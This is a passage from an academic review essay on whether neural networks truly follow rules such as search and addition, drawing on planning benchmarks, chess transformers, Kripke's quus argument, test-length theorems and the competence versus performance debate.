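Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 has largely learned the logic of search and not just its style. R1's backtracking supports this conclusion, but they analyzed selected examples by hand. A model's written reasoning also may not be what produced its answer, as in the sums where models wrote wrong digits and still got the right total.

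Being good at single steps is not the same as exploring well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about planning problems. They then compared statistical models of the results. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two levels of difficulty, b₁ and b₂:

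P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

The function σ turns a number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability mattered most for questions about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what they change. The second mattered most for questions about whether a situation can ever arise or must arise in every successful plan.

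Larger models and longer chains of thought improved the first ability but hardly improved the second. In a further test, the models kept files of situations still to explore, situations already visited and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use these files were no more accurate overall than with an ordinary chain of thought. Keeping records was evidently not enough to make these models explore well, though the results may not carry over to the much larger models in the table above.

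### Chess without a search program

Every chess position fits on the same 64 squares, whether the best move is obvious or takes long calculation to find. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, finds its moves by searching through possible replies. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights, trained to predict the scores that Stockfish gives to the legal moves in a position. The network played the move with the highest predicted score, without searching through replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

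The network played without a search program, but it might still look ahead within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero, with its search switched off. By replacing activations on single squares, they found that the network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the square where its own following move would land. A probe could predict that later move with 92% accuracy. The positions were puzzles with one clear best line, so the result is evidence of looking a few moves ahead along one line in favorable cases, not of comparing several lines. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the same network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative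 lines, but that this varies greatly between positions.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well a chess transformer handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a network of 270 million weights on about 528 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move. They first removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as one with three white queens. Nothing restricted the network's output to legal moves.

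All of the model's moves were legal on ordinary positions, compared with 97.2% on positions with extra pieces and 90.2% on boards with up to 15 knights. It fully solved 58.8% of puzzles from ordinary positions and 54.7% of puzzles from the excluded kinds. The rules of movement clearly carried over, and so did much of the skill at finding a decisive move.

The model agreed with Stockfish much less often in other unfamiliar positions. It picked Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of ordinary positions, 30.5% of positions with extra pieces, and 22.7% of starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The last figure is hard to interpret because an opening position usually offers several good moves.

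Whole games are a better measure. The network played against five versions of Stockfish weakened to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In Horde, a variant in which one side has 36 pawns and no king, the opponents were versions of a related program. The third column gives ratings relative to the average of the six players.

| Game | Place among six | Relative rating | Rating on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 | 1550 |
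| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 1178 |

These ratings imply that the network would score about 66% against Stockfish level 2 in standard chess but only 33% in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, it did about equally well in the two variants. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps them as well as the network, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games.

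### Must a strong predictor search internally?

Chess provides the best case that stored evaluations are enough. A stored evaluation is a general way of judging positions, contained in the network's weights, not a list of positions. Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each of the 528 million training positions, or 25 years of computing in total. Training compressed the results into the weights, so the network can use them without repeating the search. The puzzles with excluded kinds of positions suggest that such judgments generalize well beyond the training examples.

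The argument against relying on stored evaluations is that they don't cover every problem. The chess network performed worse relative to Stockfish when the pieces started in a different order, and it ranked last when the aim of the game changed. For 3-SAT, nobody knows a quick way to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, a network that does a fixed amount of work per pass could not classify every hard formula correctly, however much it had stored.

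The loss of strength in Chess960 doesn't show that the network lacks search, because a program that looks a few moves ahead still has to judge the positions where it stops looking. If those judgments are poor on unusual boards, it will also play worse. Stockfish can make up for poor judgments by looking further. Grandmaster strength doesn't show that Ruoss and colleagues' network searches, either. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from changing its activations, not from its results.

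In chess, the experiments don't support the claim that a strong predictor must contain deep search. Good evaluations, possibly with some look-ahead, are enough to beat most people. The claim is more plausible for hard constraint problems, where the best models write thousands of tokens and backtrack as they go. But these models search over many forward passes, using the text as memory, so no single pass has to contain the whole search. When the text gives the solution immediately after the formula, as in Yudkowsky's example of a product followed by its prime factors, the predictor can't write out intermediate steps, so any search would have to fit within its layers.

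## Can test results alone settle which procedure a model follows?

The chess network Leela's results could not show whether it looks ahead. Any test that records only questions and answers has the same problem, because different procedures can give the same right answers, and a wrong answer can have more than one possible cause.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quus:

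x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The skeptic argues that if she wants to go on as before, she should answer 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

Her past answers cannot be that fact. One might reply by adding the answers she would have given if asked, since she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke raises two problems for this reply. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, so the skeptic can redefine quus to agree with addition on every pair she could handle and differ from it beyond that. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget carries in long sums. If her rule is whatever she is disposed to answer, forgetting the carry is part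 of the rule and she never makes a mistake. We can call it a mistake only if we already know that she means addition.

Kripke's question is about meaning, and researchers can test a neural network without answering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that his skeptic allows the woman to consult every fact about her mind and behavior, so even examining her brain would not settle what she means. A researcher who wants to know what a network will do with 40-digit numbers is asking about a mechanism, and the network's weights and activations are relevant evidence. But both of Kripke's problems affect a researcher who has only the network's answers.

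Some real networks add in a way that resembles quus. The place codes in McLeish and colleagues' networks ended at about 120 digits, and the networks could not add longer numbers. Testing every length up to 100 digits would not have revealed this limit.

Still, a network that runs out of codes is different from one that checks whether a number is large and, if so, writes 5. The philosopher David Lewis argued similarly that nothing in a person who adds in the ordinary way amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently, and that quus is less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra case. Simon Blackburn argued that dispositions can extend beyond what is physically possible. For example, a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay on the way there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could stay the same on Alpha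 Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers of every size. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she has the potential to do so now.

Boghossian's objection has less force against some networks, because researchers can extend them in practice. The looped network that failed on 16-vertex paths with three loops solved them with six, using the same weights. That experiment changes how the network runs, so it provides evidence that testing the network on more questions could not.

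*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes from Kripke's argument that testing on longer inputs only adds finitely many more examples. It proposes testing whether a model can state a general rule. In one test, a model reads a word problem, writes a formula with variables in place of the numbers, and applies it to a second problem with the same structure. A correct formula covers infinitely many cases, so it is better evidence of what the model can express than a correct number is. It does not show that the model uses the formula when it calculates, just as Claude's description of the carry method did not show that Claude used that method.

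### Assumptions that rule out quus

A few examples can determine a rule completely if other assumptions exclude the alternatives. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, show this for operations on lists. They assume two symmetries: the result is the same whether items are replaced before or after the operation, and whether every copy of chosen items is deleted before or after it.

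Suppose an operation has both symmetries and turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. By replacement, it must reverse every pair of different items. To find out what it does to [2, 4, 3], we can delete one item at a time:

- without the 4, the result must be [3, 2]
- without the 2, it must be [3, 4]
- without the 3, it must be [4, 2].

Only [3, 4, 2] meets all three conditions. The same reasoning works for longer lists, so a single example with two items determines the operation at every length.

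However, no finite set of answers can prove that a network has these symmetries, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a skeptic could question the symmetries too. Their result also doesn't apply to addition, because an operation with the deletion symmetry only outputs items that were in its input.

A network's design can supply a symmetry instead. Wei argues that if the carry rule could be different at the tenth digit, experience with the first nine would give no reason to expect success there. Wei's network applies the same local rule at every position, so its success on short numbers is better evidence of how it will do on long ones than the same success would be for a transformer with a separate code for each position.

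### How long would a test have to be?

Another way to exclude alternatives is to limit the size of the program that a network could contain. Yang and colleagues study how long the test inputs would then have to be. Their programs, written in the counting language C-RASP, accept some strings and reject others. The length complexity for size c is the smallest length N such that any two programs of size c or less that ever disagree also disagree on some string of at most N symbols. A tester who knew N could try every string up to that length, and only one function would remain possible.

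For any given size, N is finite, because there are only finitely many programs of that size. But Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute N, or even an upper limit for it, for every size. Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are equations such as x² + 2 = y³ for which only whole-number solutions count. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution. The proof turns this question into one about programs:

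1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z.
2. Represent a proposed solution as a string, in which the number of times a letter occurs is the value of that variable.
3. Write a program that checks each small equation by counting. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two x's, followed by three y's with two z's before each: xx zzy zzy zzy. It therefore contains six z's. Extra marker symbols allow the program to check that every group of z's has the right length.
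4. Join the strings for all the small equations, and check that each variable has the same value throughout.

The finished program accepts a string only if it represents a solution. It disagrees with a program that rejects everything on at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution. If we could compute a sufficient test length, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by running the finished program on every string up to that length. But no algorithm can decide this for every equation, by Matiyasevich's theorem.

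The programs in this proof correspond to transformers with two layers, so the result holds for two layers or more. The proof assumes that the network does not round numbers inside attention. Real computers do round them, and for networks with fixed precision throughout, there is a computable limit.

| Type of network | Test length that is always enough |
|---|---|
| One-layer C-RASP programs | Computable, and polynomial in the largest constant in the program |
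| Two or more layers, no rounding inside attention | No computable length |
| Fixed precision throughout | Exponential in the size of the network |

The exponential length in the last row is sometimes necessary. For example, a program might accept a string of a's only if it contains exactly 1,048,576 of them. The program is short because that number has only 21 binary digits. On every shorter string, it gives the same output as a program that rejects everything. Each additional binary digit doubles the length at which the two programs' outputs first differ.

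Henry and colleagues give an explicit length limit, C, for comparing two fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers and no positional encodings. If the two networks agree on every string of up to C tokens, they agree on all strings. At fixed precision, a network reading a string passes through a series of states and never returns to one it has left. C is at least as large as the longest possible series for the two networks together, so if they disagree on any string, they also disagree on one of at most C tokens.

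C is the smaller of two values. One is the number of ways to choose s items from rL + s, where L is the number of layers, s is the number of different symbols and r is a constant that depends on the precision. If r were 100, this value would be about 5 × 10²⁴ for a six-layer network whose symbols are the ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign. The other value includes the number of values the computer can represent, raised to a power that grows with the size of the attention heads. With 65,536 representable values and heads of size 64, that term alone is about 10³¹³. These upper limits are too large to give a practical guarantee, though shorter tests may be enough for a particular pair of networks.

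Nobody can test every string, so Henry and colleagues also derive a guarantee for random samples. If two networks disagree on at most a share ε of random strings up to a sufficient length, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. The sufficient length is somewhat more than s × C, but sampling longer strings greatly reduces the number of samples needed. With two symbols and C = 20, a random string of 20 tokens is guaranteed only about a one-in-a-million chance of being long and varied enough to reveal a disagreement. For 40 tokens, the guaranteed chance is 56%. The number of samples required is inversely proportional to this chance, so doubling the length reduces the number by a factor of about 590,000.

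These theorems are less relevant to ordinary tests than the enormous numbers make them seem, because they concern the worst case. Nothing in ordinary training data would lead a network to treat strings of exactly 1,048,576 a's as an exception. The theorems also don't apply to ordinary addition of numbers of any length, because C-RASP cannot express it. The guarantee for random strings doesn't cover rare inputs, such as sums in which a carry passes through fifty columns.

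Even agreement on every possible input would show only which function a model computes, not which procedure it follows. Repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for every pair of numbers, so comparing correct answers can't tell them apart, though the time they take or the mistakes they lead to might. A long test can still make one explanation far more likely than others. Wei's network adds million-digit numbers by applying the same rule at every position, so any other explanation would need a rule that works at that length but fails somewhere else.

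### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Failures are ambiguous too, because they can come from missing knowledge or from difficulty applying it. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Most English speakers struggle with "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked" because they run out of working memory, even though it follows the rules they use in shorter sentences. But an English speaker who never learned Mandarin fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

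Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys because they lack control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that competence is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

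Firestone describes comparable cases in image recognition. One network classified an abstract pattern as a crossword puzzle, which is less absurd given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In another case, such obstacles did not explain why networks failed to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples for one version of the task, while the best network still performed at chance after a million.

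Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a success hides a lack of competence, but rarely suspect that a failure hides competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model knows anything. They list three things that can hide it:

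- The test may demand something extra. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the required format but assigns a higher probability to the right completion.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental network filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal repetitions and correctly after more.
- Another process may interfere, as memorized answers did in Nanda and colleagues' network after it had formed a general circuit for addition.

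Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received no examples. When a later study put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that human knowledge of grammar may be less perfect than linguists assume. If so, errors made under matched conditions should count against both people and models, which treats them equally without excusing the model.

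### The strict view and a person with pencil and paper

Wei rejects such allowances when a rule has no exceptions. Wei argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally calculate 2 + 2 = 5, so a model that makes such errors is "completely failing to understand addition". Wei also describes the human brain as the only known system that generalizes perfectly to any length.

The research Wei cites in support found that children learn, within years of starting to count, that every number has a next one. This finding is evidence about what children understand, but not about how accurately they add long numbers.

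An adult who tries to add two 20-digit numbers in her head will probably fail, but she will probably succeed with pencil and paper. The paper gives her somewhere to store the digits and carries without adding to her knowledge of addition, so her failure without it was a failure of performance. The same may be true of a transformer that fails in a single forward pass but succeeds when it writes out its steps.

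If the child had to add two numbers of a million digits each, the sum would take her almost twelve days at one column per second. If she made one uncorrected mistake per thousand columns, her chance of getting the whole sum right would be less than one in 10⁴³⁴. By the strict standard, Wei's network, which made no errors at this length, understands addition, but no child does. To maintain that the child understands addition, Wei would have to allow for human slips and then explain why the same allowance shouldn't apply to models.

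There may be good reasons to treat a person's addition errors differently from a model's errors in particular cases. If we point to a column where the person forgot the carry, she can recalculate it, recognize the mistake and give the correct digit. If she does the sum again, her mistakes will also mostly be in different columns. Some model errors also change position between attempts, such as those of o4-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, while its errors on Checker Jumping kept recurring at the same positions. Both kinds of error violate the strict standard, so applying it would hide the difference between them.

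Wei's standard suits a different purpose. An engineer who needs exact sums at every length should reject a component that is right 98% of the time, whatever procedure it follows.

### When does a limit become an excuse?

Allowing for limits makes it possible to excuse any failure by any model, a risk the strict view avoids. Someone could claim that a model knows addition but can handle no more than 20 digits, and give its failure at 21 digits as the only evidence for the limit. Even someone who follows quus could be described as adding but making a mistake whenever a number reaches 57.

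A version of this problem arises in the debate about Kripke. Jared Warren proposed that a person means addition if she reliably gives the sum under normal conditions, such as being sober and rested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can object that these conditions do not exclude a person who means quus and gives the sum by mistake. Excluding her would require building addition into the definition of "normal", which assumes what the proposal is supposed to explain. A tester who defines a model's limits as the conditions under which it adds correctly is reasoning in the same circular way.

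*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* suggests that a sudden collapse in performance indicates that a system learned patterns tied to its training data, because limits of memory or numerical precision should make a rule-following system decline gradually. However, the adder with room for 20 columns and Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula both produce steep drops without any such patterns, and a model that only estimates its carries may decline gradually.

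Evidence for a limit is stronger when it is independent of the failure that the limit is supposed to explain. Researchers can sometimes calculate a limit's effect before the test, for example by counting the tokens needed to list the moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The explanation then makes a prediction that can turn out to be false, and the token limit did not account for the failures at 8 disks.

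Researchers can also remove the suspected limit and see whether the model succeeds, as long as doing so doesn't supply the missing procedure. Extra loops with the same weights meet this condition better than place codes, which also line up the columns. A prompt that spells out the algorithm tests whether a model can follow it, not whether the model had already learned it. Raju and Netrapalli included detailed pseudocode in their dynamic programming prompts, although the models could already describe the algorithm. Accuracy still fell on longer lists, so the cause cannot have been that the models lacked a description of the procedure.

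Some failures are hard to attribute to limits on memory or computation. Lake and Baroni's model did worse with yellow than with green, which a memory limit would explain only if yellow took more memory than green. Llama 3.3 usually failed on the pigeonhole formulas after Verma rearranged them.

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure is to look inside the model, as Saparov and colleagues did with the network whose search stopped at a lookahead of 14. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that a circuit found this way may contribute little to the network's output, so researchers still have to change the circuit and check that the answers change as predicted.
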